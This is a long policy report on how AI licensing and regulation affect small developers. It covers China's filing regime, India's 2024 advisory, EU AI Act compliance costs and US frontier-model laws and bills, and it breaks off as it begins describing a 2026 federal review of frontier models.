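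The Chinese state covers some of the cost of its rules. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization offers local developers subsidies for rented computing power, the use of other companies' models and training data (*上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, 2026). State-backed funds also invest in model developers. Singer and Sheehan describe how state-owned companies and local governments were rushing to adopt DeepSeek's models when venture capital for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in early 2025. If a government licensed AI without such support, more small companies might fail.

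Enforcement has also been uneven. Products for business customers get less scrutiny than public chatbots, and many small products seem to have reached the public without meeting the rules. A campaign against abuses in AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 products by July 2026, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number that had completed either kind of filing by the end of October, although some of the products may have broken other rules. L-squared noticed that this gives some small companies a perverse incentive to stay small. A company that doesn't need an app store can skip the filing, but then it has to avoid becoming popular enough for regulators to notice. This discourages growth as revenue thresholds do, but companies don't know where the threshold is.

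Large companies tried to influence the rules. The first draft, in April 2023, would have required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. After scholars objected publicly and Baidu lobbied quietly, the final version was less strict. Singer and Sheehan attribute the change partly to the government's fear of falling behind after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Baidu's lobbying helped make the rule easier for every developer to meet, whereas the theory of regulatory capture suggests that Baidu should have wanted a rule too costly for its smaller rivals.

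### A test of political content

The Chinese case may not apply elsewhere, mainly because of what officials test for. Their questions cover matters such as "incitement to subvert state power" and discrimination. The 2024 version of the standard, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, included guidance on how models should answer questions about China's political system and history. American proposals mostly concern whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control.

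A developer can meet a content test with extra training, keyword filters and a list of questions to refuse, and can check the results itself against a published standard. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen takes specialists, secure facilities and methods that scientists still dispute. A safety license could therefore cost each applicant much more than a Chinese filing. Far fewer developers might need one, however, because a small translation tool can give a forbidden answer about Chinese history but is unlikely to help design a weapon.

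China's experience counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument, that required approval will by itself drive out new companies. It is less informative about universities, hobbyists and startups without rich backers, and it does not show how many more companies there would be without the rules. Sheehan, who uses China to argue that regulation and competition are compatible, says that regulation did not cause China to catch up.

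### India's two-week requirement

India tried to introduce a permission requirement with almost none of this machinery. On March 1, 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent internet platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before making "under-testing" or unreliable AI models available to Indian users, and to label the output of such models as possibly wrong. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done to comply. The advisory came about a week after a government minister accused Google of breaking Indian law over its Gemini chatbot's unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

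The advisory did not define an under-tested model, name any tests that a model had to pass, set a deadline for officials to decide, or exempt small companies. Its legal force was uncertain because an advisory is not a statute. It may not have created a license in the strict sense, but a cautious company could have treated it as one and waited for permission.

Startup founders objected within days. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a bad move by India. Pratik Desai, whose startup was developing AI tools for Indian farmers, said the news was demotivating after four years of work on the problem. General-purpose language models make mistakes unpredictably, so almost any of them could have counted as unreliable.

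On March 4, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state responsible for policy at the technology ministry, wrote on social media that the permission requirement was meant for large platforms and would not apply to startups. He also described permission and labeling as a kind of insurance for platforms, because users could otherwise sue them over an untested product. This resembles the argument that a license can help a company win trust, but he applied it to large platforms, which needed that help least. The exemption for startups appeared only in his posts, and the advisory stayed the same for another 11 days.

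The ministry replaced the advisory on March 15 with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report and kept the requirement for labels. The original was in place for two weeks, too short to have a measurable effect on market shares. But the episode shows how quickly a vague rule can alarm small developers, even when the government says it is meant for large ones. China's rules were also vague at first, but its regulator already had a filing system and a year's experience with algorithms when it began to review chatbots.

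India has since relied on subsidies, guidelines and content rules. In the same month as the advisory, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a program of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) that includes cheap computing power for startups and researchers. The ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 favored voluntary measures and existing law over a separate AI statute. In February 2026 the government amended its internet rules to require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video and to make platforms remove unlawful content faster. Neither the guidelines nor the amended rules require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

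## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has taken a different approach from China and India. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, creates no general AI license, and companies can train models and sell most AI products without official approval. But "high-risk" systems must pass a conformity assessment before entering the market. The maker can often do this assessment itself, so the cost of meeting the requirements may burden a small company more than waiting for permission.

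The assessment rules do not apply yet, so every estimate of their cost is a forecast. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Which systems are high-risk

An annex to the Act lists the purposes that make a system high-risk, including identifying people by their faces, screening job applicants, grading students, judging creditworthiness, running critical infrastructure and assisting police or judges. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if, for example, it only does a narrow preparatory task and does not profile people. Its maker must still document why it is exempt and register the system.

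AI also counts as high-risk when it performs a safety function in a product that European safety law normally requires an outside body to check, as it does for many medical devices and lifts. The Omnibus narrowed this group. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people, and AI in machinery now falls mainly under machinery law.

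Neither definition depends on the size of the company. Software for ranking job applicants is a high-risk system even if a startup with three employees sells it, while a big studio's video game usually is not.

### When the maker can assess its own product

For most of the listed purposes, including hiring, education and credit, the maker does the assessment alone:

1. It checks its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products.
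2. It compares the product's technical documents and development process with the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security.
3. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

No official has to approve the result, though authorities can inspect the documents later and order a faulty system off the market.

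Biometric systems are an exception. Their makers can do their own assessments only if they have fully applied European technical standards or substitute specifications from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Otherwise they must hire a notified body, an organization that a government has authorized to assess products.

For AI in a regulated product, the existing product law determines the assessment procedure. Some product laws let a maker do its own assessment if it follows technical standards. The maker keeps that option only if it also follows standards that cover all the AI requirements.

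The Omnibus added the rule in the Act that comes closest to a license. The rule mostly affects large companies. It covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment, although notified bodies carry it out on the Commission's behalf.

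### Duties for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. Its developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

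The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need approval before release, so these rules amount to registration with substantial extra duties.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. At the 2023 chip price used earlier for that bill, reaching it would cost at least $13 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. It can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that it considers as capable as those above it.

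Developers that publish a model's parameters under a free and open-source license don't have to provide the technical documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. It also doesn't cover high-risk systems, so a university that released an open-source tool for grading students would need a conformity assessment.

### Companies that modify a model

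Many small companies adapt a larger developer's model instead of training their own. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the number of organizations using one Microsoft service for adapting models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. If each had the full duties of a model provider, the Act would apply to far more small companies than one would expect from its compute threshold.

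Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Even above the threshold, the company's duties cover only the modification. Williams and colleagues note that the AI Office expects very few companies to be affected.

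The one-third threshold protects small developers but leaves a safety gap. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and that most of the modifications studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Other research found that developers could cheaply remove a model's safety training. A dangerous modification can therefore fall far below the threshold.

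A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by adapting an existing one, for example by changing a general chatbot to screen job applicants. It then needs technical information that may be available only from the original supplier. The Omnibus specifies what the supplier must share, including documentation, known limitations and access for testing, and adds fines for suppliers that refuse. But a supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A large supplier could use this exception to keep customers out of markets it wants for itself.

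### The dispute over a small company's costs

The most detailed cost estimate dates from before the Commission proposed the Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that, for an average AI product costing €170,000 to develop, meeting the technical requirements would cost €29,277 a year, or 17% of the product's value. An examination by an outside body would add about €23,000, for a first-year total of about €52,000.

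Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a much higher figure. According to the press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a typical small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, or about 40% of profit for a company with annual revenue of €10 million.

*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), published by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, disputes Mueller's figure. It gives the study's original estimates as €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a new quality management system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it, and suggests that Mueller may have added the two upper figures.

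But their own study also adds them, giving a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system. Mueller's figure is the top of that range. Their better objection is that only a company without such a system pays this much, and that most of it is a one-time cost.

The table uses the study's upper estimates for that company in its first year, with and without an existing system. It leaves out the €29,277 for technical requirements, which the company would pay either way.

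| Cost (euros) | No quality system yet | Quality system already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the quality system | 160,100 | 5,380 |
| Training staff | 1,600 | 1,070 |
| An employee to oversee the system | 62,400 | 0 |
| Information security system | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Documents | 33,200 | 33,200 |
| Outside audits and reviews | 114,150 | 114,150 |
| Total | 401,450 | 183,800 |

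The last column includes no extra cost for the overseeing employee because Renda and colleagues describe this work as normal practice for a company that already has a quality system, although their own totals include the €62,400.

Mueller also assumed that an outside assessor would review the product. A company that assessed its own product could avoid the €114,150 for audits and reviews, which would reduce the totals to €287,300 and €69,650. The assumption about the quality system changes the total by €217,650, nearly twice as much as the choice of assessor.

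ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left the quality system out of their estimate because most AI makers already had one. That is plausible for a medical device company, but less so for a startup that makes hiring software. Renda and colleagues say small companies are less likely to have such a system and warn that its cost could deter newcomers. For a hiring-software startup with 100 employees and no quality system, their figures imply a first-year cost of €187,300 to €287,300, plus the cost of meeting the technical requirements. This is less than Mueller's maximum but much more than the €52,000 estimate.

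Their figures also illustrate a fixed compliance cost. A company with 50 employees and no quality system would pay up to €319,000, about 80% as much as one twice its size. However, the calculation depends on assumptions about which costs are fixed, and most of the numbers came from one health software expert at Philips. Six of 11 respondents at a workshop considered that expert's estimates the most realistic.

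### The €31 billion estimate

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), a think tank report, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. The study's highest estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to almost exactly that amount. Those estimates assume that every AI system in Europe has to meet the requirements and that companies do none of the required work already.

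Renda and colleagues also calculated the cost if only 10% of systems were high-risk and companies already met some of the requirements. With the same forecast of AI investment, the five-year total falls to €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessments. The lower share of high-risk systems reduces the estimate tenfold, and companies' existing practices reduce it by a further factor of about 1.3.

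Nobody knew what share of AI systems would be high-risk, but the Commission expected 5% to 15%. Mueller argued that industries representing about 35% of the economy were high-risk. Even that share would imply a compliance cost of about €8.5 billion, not counting conformity assessments. The study's researchers replied that the Act covers particular uses within an industry, such as grading students, not the whole industry.

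### Other estimates

Labor costs are another reason the 2021 study's estimates may be too low. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, called its wage of €32 an hour unrealistic for AI developers and compliance staff, and estimated that a quality system would cost €400,000 or more. Most experts at the study's own workshop also thought the wage was too low. If labor cost twice as much, the €29,277 for technical requirements would rise to about €53,000.

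Intellera's *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022) modeled a company with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, reports the estimated compliance cost as €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue. Help from EU-funded innovation hubs would reduce it to €229,444.

More recent figures are harder to interpret. A €31 billion cost appears again in the title of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an opinion article by the head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE. The Omnibus acknowledges that late standards and slow preparation by governments have made the burden "heavier than expected", but does not say by how much.

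The 2021 estimates do not cover general-purpose models, because the Commission's original proposal had no separate duties for them. If such duties cost $2 million, the same as the hypothetical license application under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, they would add about 15% to the computing cost of a model at the European threshold, ten times the share at the bill's threshold. The lower European threshold therefore matters more to a startup than to a leading lab.

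The 2021 study also does not estimate the cost of delay. It notes that a basic French security certificate takes about three months and a Dutch one up to two months. Such waits matter most for AI products whose prices fall quickly. A medical device or hiring tool probably loses value more slowly, since its customers also pay for reliability and suitability for their work.

### Relief for small and mid-sized companies

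European law counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and stays below certain financial limits. Under the Act, these companies pay lower assessment fees, can submit simpler technical documents and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes. But as PYMNTS's *Not Just for Big Tech* notes, they still have to meet the core requirements.

Lower fees help only companies that use an outside body. In the table's first column, a 50% discount on audits and reviews would reduce the total by 14%. Simplifying the quality system could save more because it is the largest cost. The original Act allowed simplification only for companies with fewer than ten employees, and the Omnibus extended it to all small and medium-sized companies. The Commission still has to specify which elements these companies can simplify.

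A company cannot use this simplification if it has a "partner" or "linked" enterprise. A startup that sold a 25% stake to a large technology company would generally lose access to it, although shares held by venture capital funds usually do not count.

The Omnibus also extended some of the relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the smaller category but have fewer than 750 employees. They can now use the simpler documents and build a quality system in proportion to their size. Their maximum fines are also lower. For most violations, the maximum for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, while for a small or mid-sized company it is whichever is lower. For a small mid-cap with revenue of €100 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €3 million. This reduces the disadvantage of outgrowing the smaller category, but the separate fines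 for providers of general-purpose models include no such reduction.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under officials' supervision before selling it. Small companies can generally take part for free. If a company follows the agreed plan in good faith, authorities will not fine it for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for any damage. The European Union requires every member state to have a sandbox running by August 2027, a year later than originally planned. Spain began early and chose 12 high-risk systems for its pilot in 2025, too few to show whether sandboxes help newcomers compete.

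### Who writes the technical standards

The Act describes its requirements in general terms, so much of the detail will come from technical standards. Authorities presume that a company meeting the official European standards complies with the parts of the Act those standards cover. Standards also determine whether makers of biometric systems can avoid an outside assessment.

Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards at the Commission's request. Experts draft them in committees, and the national standards bodies vote on the drafts. Small companies can take part through their national body, and the Act requires governments to make this easier. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association, also represents them at the European level but has no vote.

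The main obstacle is the time needed to influence a standard, which matters much more than the price of buying one, about €100 in the 2021 study. At the study's wage, an employee who spent one day a week on standards would cost about €12,800 a year, before travel. A large company can afford several such experts, spread the cost over many products, and propose its existing practices as the standard. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) lists the timetable, complex stakeholder dynamics and the cost of access to the finished texts among the challenges of writing the AI standards.

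Late standards also hurt small companies by leaving each company to work out for itself what evidence is enough, as the first makers of new medical devices had to do in the United States. Without the standards, some companies that could have assessed their own products would also need a notified body. The Omnibus cites the late standards as a reason for postponing the rules.

### The new deadlines

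The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to start.

| Requirement | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for the listed sensitive purposes | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| A sandbox in every member state | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |

The delay gives small companies more time to prepare, but it also gives existing products an advantage. A system already on the market when the rules start can stay there without an assessment unless its design changes significantly. If one company launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and a competitor launches a similar one a month later, only the competitor needs an assessment. New York's BitLicense gave existing companies a similar head start.

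A significant design change ends this protection, so companies that often redesign their products will lose it quickly. Those that leave an old system unchanged can keep selling it, which gives them a reason to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

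## American laws that exempt smaller developers

While the EU's AI Act mostly simplifies small companies' duties, American legislators who regulate frontier models have generally exempted small developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would do the same nationally.

None of these laws requires developers to get a license. Developers have to publish information, report incidents and in some cases hire auditors, but they don't need government approval before releasing a model. The laws are therefore weak evidence about licensing, though they are useful for studying how size exemptions work.

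### California's vetoed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any other model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. Developers would have had to certify every year that they met safety requirements. The April version would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to review the certifications and charge fees, according to the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

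Startups and their investors campaigned against the bill. Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, organized a letter from founders, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill publicly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the most common criticism of the threshold was that it would cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper. Founders also worried that the legal risk could stop Meta and other large companies from publishing open-weight models, which would hurt startups that built on those models even if they were too small for the bill to cover.

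Wiener amended the bill that summer to address the first complaint. He dropped the performance condition and added a second test, so that the bill covered a model only if the computing power used to train it also cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have been responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. In August, Wiener also removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

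Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for nearly the opposite reason. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. The cost test that Wiener had added to protect startups made the bill more open to this objection.

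### The laws that followed

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

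New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. Its final text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a large developer to file a statement of its owners and contacts and pay a share of the program's running costs before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This is a registration rather than a license, because the developer only has to file and pay. An office of the Department of Financial Services, which also issues the BitLicense, runs the program. The office opened registration in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by January 1, 2027.

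Small developers above the compute threshold still have to report on their models, but the section that sets the main fines mentions only large developers. The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research. A big university can have revenue well above $500 million, so without this exemption it would count as a large developer if it trained a frontier model.

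Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), written shortly before the bill was signed, the law also has a registration program like New York's.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan and others proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Franklin said it would let smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), has three levels of developer, all starting at the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer has also had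 revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Safety plan, reasonable care, shutdown capability, yearly audit | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
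| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Risk framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus registration; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to RAISE, plus yearly audits from 2028 | $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
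| FRONTIER Act (federal, July version) | Three levels, based on compute, revenue and spending | Model and incident reports for all; framework, registration and audits for large developers; licensed auditors for very large ones | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Pending; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have no size exemption. The commerce secretary could suspend any model above the compute threshold that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and the developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds until the secretary issued a final order. If the price of a given capability fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimated, it would drop about 27% during those 45 days. Losing that time would hurt a company with only one model most.

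An order would also normally cover modified versions of the suspended model. If the order also bound a small company that offered a fine-tuned version, the company could lose its product even though it had no duties under the rest of the bill.

### Compute, revenue and spending thresholds

Whether a law exempts a developer can depend on what its threshold measures, as three hypothetical developers show. The first is an efficient lab that trains an excellent model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, spends $50 million a year on AI and earns $20 million. The second is a new lab with rich investors and no products that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and spends $1.5 billion a year. The third is a retailer with revenue of $50 billion that spends $300 million a year on AI and trains one model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

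| Developer | Above 10²⁶ operations? | Large under the state laws? | Above $1 billion in yearly AI spending? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient small lab | No | No | No | No |
| Well-funded new lab | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Retailer | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The state laws put their heaviest duties on the retailer and spare the new lab, though the lab is much more likely to build a dangerous model. One such lab is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but it doesn't reliably show what the company can build.

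The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth, and models can improve a great deal in a year. New York counts revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue grew from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would not face the heavier duties until January 2028.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use spending instead. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. Counting planned spending removes the delay, and the test covers the new lab in the table. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending but requires revenue as well, so the new lab would avoid the bill's audits until its sales over three years passed $50 million.

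None of these tests covers a developer that trains a highly capable model with relatively little computing. The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would, but it would also cover developers of less capable models trained with the same amount of computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models of this kind also improve when given more time to work on an answer, which training compute does not measure.

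A spending threshold has the same gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for how the law should handle that. They argue that the law could still need special rules for the largest companies, alongside heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure from AI misuse.

Training compute is also difficult to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it includes computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. States could answer differently, so the same model might exceed the threshold in only some of them. A startup would need lawyers and engineers to find out whether it was exempt.

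A startup that lightly fine-tunes a huge open-weight model does not become a frontier developer under the RAISE Act, because a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

### Three years of falling training costs

Cheaper computing lets more developers reach a fixed compute threshold, while better algorithms let equally capable models drop below it.

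The table starts from the estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $130 million at 2023 chip prices. It assumes that the price of computing falls 30% a year. It also assumes that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models.

| Years later | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations needed to match the original model | Cost of matching it |
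|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $130 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | $130 million |
| 1 | $91 million | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $30 million |
| 2 | $64 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $7 million |
| 3 | $45 million | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.7 million |

After three years, a company that can raise $45 million has to comply, although its model may no longer be near the frontier. By then, a company with $1.7 million can match the model that first worried legislators, and it is exempt even under the European threshold. Even if algorithms improved only as fast as they did for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019, matching that model would take a fifth as many operations.

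SB 1047's $100 million test would have kept small developers exempt as computing became cheaper. In the third year, $100 million would buy about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the effective compute threshold would have more than doubled. But cheap copies of the original model would also have been exempt, which was Newsom's concern.

The FRONTIER Act makes the same tradeoff. Officials would review its thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. This would protect startups from the gradual expansion of coverage that critics of licensing fear, but Congress would have to pass another law if a model below the thresholds turned out to be dangerous.

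The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The exemption in SB 53 is therefore a judgment about present risks, and small developers cannot count on it to last.

### Do companies stay small to avoid a rule?

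Some companies stay small to avoid laws that apply only to larger ones. Many French labor laws apply only to employers with at least 50 workers, and French companies cluster just below that cutoff. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated that these laws cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor.

A revenue threshold of $500 million probably has a much weaker effect on AI companies. With the $5 million yearly cost and 20% profit margin from the earlier example, a company that doubles its revenue every year would make up the cost after about 26 days of growth, so it would have little reason to turn customers away to stay below the threshold.

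Compute thresholds are easier to avoid. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could cut the training run by a tenth and probably lose little performance. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit unclear definitions to keep models just under the threshold, and regulators to respond with costly investigations of training practices. They argue this without data on how often it happens.

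Splitting a company into smaller ones is less likely to make it count as small, because the state laws and the FRONTIER Act add up the revenue of companies under common control. The FRONTIER Act also adds up their AI spending. A startup in which a large company holds a minority stake can usually still count as small, unless the large company controls it.

### Compliance costs at mid-sized companies

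*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, suggests that the smallest companies do not always bear the heaviest burden. It uses data on workers' occupations and tasks from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of payroll that employers across the American economy spend on compliance. The average was about 1.3%. The share rose with size, peaked at around 500 employees and then fell.

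Exemptions plausibly explain the low cost at small employers, while the largest employers can spread their fixed costs over many workers. The figures leave out payments to outside lawyers and consultants, on whom small companies may rely more. They also cover ordinary regulation and predate any law on frontier models by years.

The state AI laws could create a similar peak. If the heavier duties cost every large developer $5 million a year, a lab with revenue of $20 million would pay none of that, a lab with $600 million would pay 0.8% of its revenue, and one with $60 billion would pay less than 0.01%. The companies most likely to challenge the leaders would then pay the largest share of their revenue, though 0.8% would rarely stop a growing company.

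Having more levels of requirements reduces this problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that had revenue of $600 million a year and met the spending test would need an annual audit, but not the more demanding assessments for very large developers.

### Licensing the auditors

Legislators can also license the auditors who check AI developers and leave the developers free to release models. Obernolte and Trahan proposed this in June 2026 in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, every large developer would have had to hire a federally licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization, within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The draft set the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*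 (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, requires licensed auditors only for very large developers. Other large developers could hire any competent auditor in which they had no financial interest. The licensed system would work as follows:

1. An organization applies to the Commerce Department with a plan that describes its staff, its tests and how it will keep its methods up to date.
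2. Officials grant a license if the plan is adequate and the organization is independent of the AI industry.
3. The auditor examines a developer's safety practices and reports to the government at least every six months. It can recommend changes.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the auditor then has a week to judge whether that response is enough.
5. Officials can revoke the auditor's license if its methods become obsolete or if it misses serious weaknesses in the models it assessed.

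This is a true license, but for auditors rather than developers, so an official's slow decision would delay a new auditor without delaying a model.

A shortage of auditors could still delay assessments. If three licensed organizations each have one qualified team and an assessment takes four months, together they can complete nine a year. Five very large developers that each need two a year would require ten. Auditors could then charge more or give priority to established clients.

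There may well be few auditors at first, because much of the expertise is inside AI companies and a strict independence rule would exclude people who still depend on those companies for money. An earlier version of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to *SB 53*, a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law requires no audits.

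The FRONTIER Act has several protections against a shortage of auditors. Auditors could subcontract specialized work and would have broad immunity from lawsuits, which should encourage organizations to enter the business. The requirement to hire an auditor would begin no sooner than a year after the first auditor with spare capacity was licensed. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of auditors, their capacity and any barriers to entry.

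A company that became very large later would have less protection, because it would have only 90 days to find a licensed auditor, and the bill makes no exception if all of them are busy. The fine could reach $1 million a day, but a company with billions in revenue could pay that for a while and keep releasing models. Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, a shortage of testers could delay releases, because independent organizations would test each model before the government approved it.

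Licensing could also concentrate the auditing industry. Three agencies issue more than 90% of American credit ratings, although several others are registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission. These three were already well established when the government began recognizing rating agencies in 1975, so that system doesn't fully explain their dominance. But clients and officials would prefer AI auditors they already knew, which is the same problem new rating agencies face.

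Licensed auditors might also help small developers that are not required to hire them. A startup could pay for a voluntary assessment as evidence of its model's quality and keep selling the model while the auditor worked.

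## The federal review of frontier models in 2026

While Congress and the states debated bills, federal officials began deciding when companies could release some American models to the public, although no new law assigned them this role. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a license for two models that Anthropic had just released. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request. The White House then completed a framework for reviewing such models. It calls the framework voluntary and had not published it by mid-October.

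The first companies that officials restricted were two leading labs, although critics of licensing expect it to hurt small developers most. Smaller developers could still be at a disadvantage if customers prefer reviewed models, or if only large companies know the rules.

### The executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It offered Mythos only to selected organizations for defensive work, through its Project Glasswing program. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says in its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the announcement led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2.

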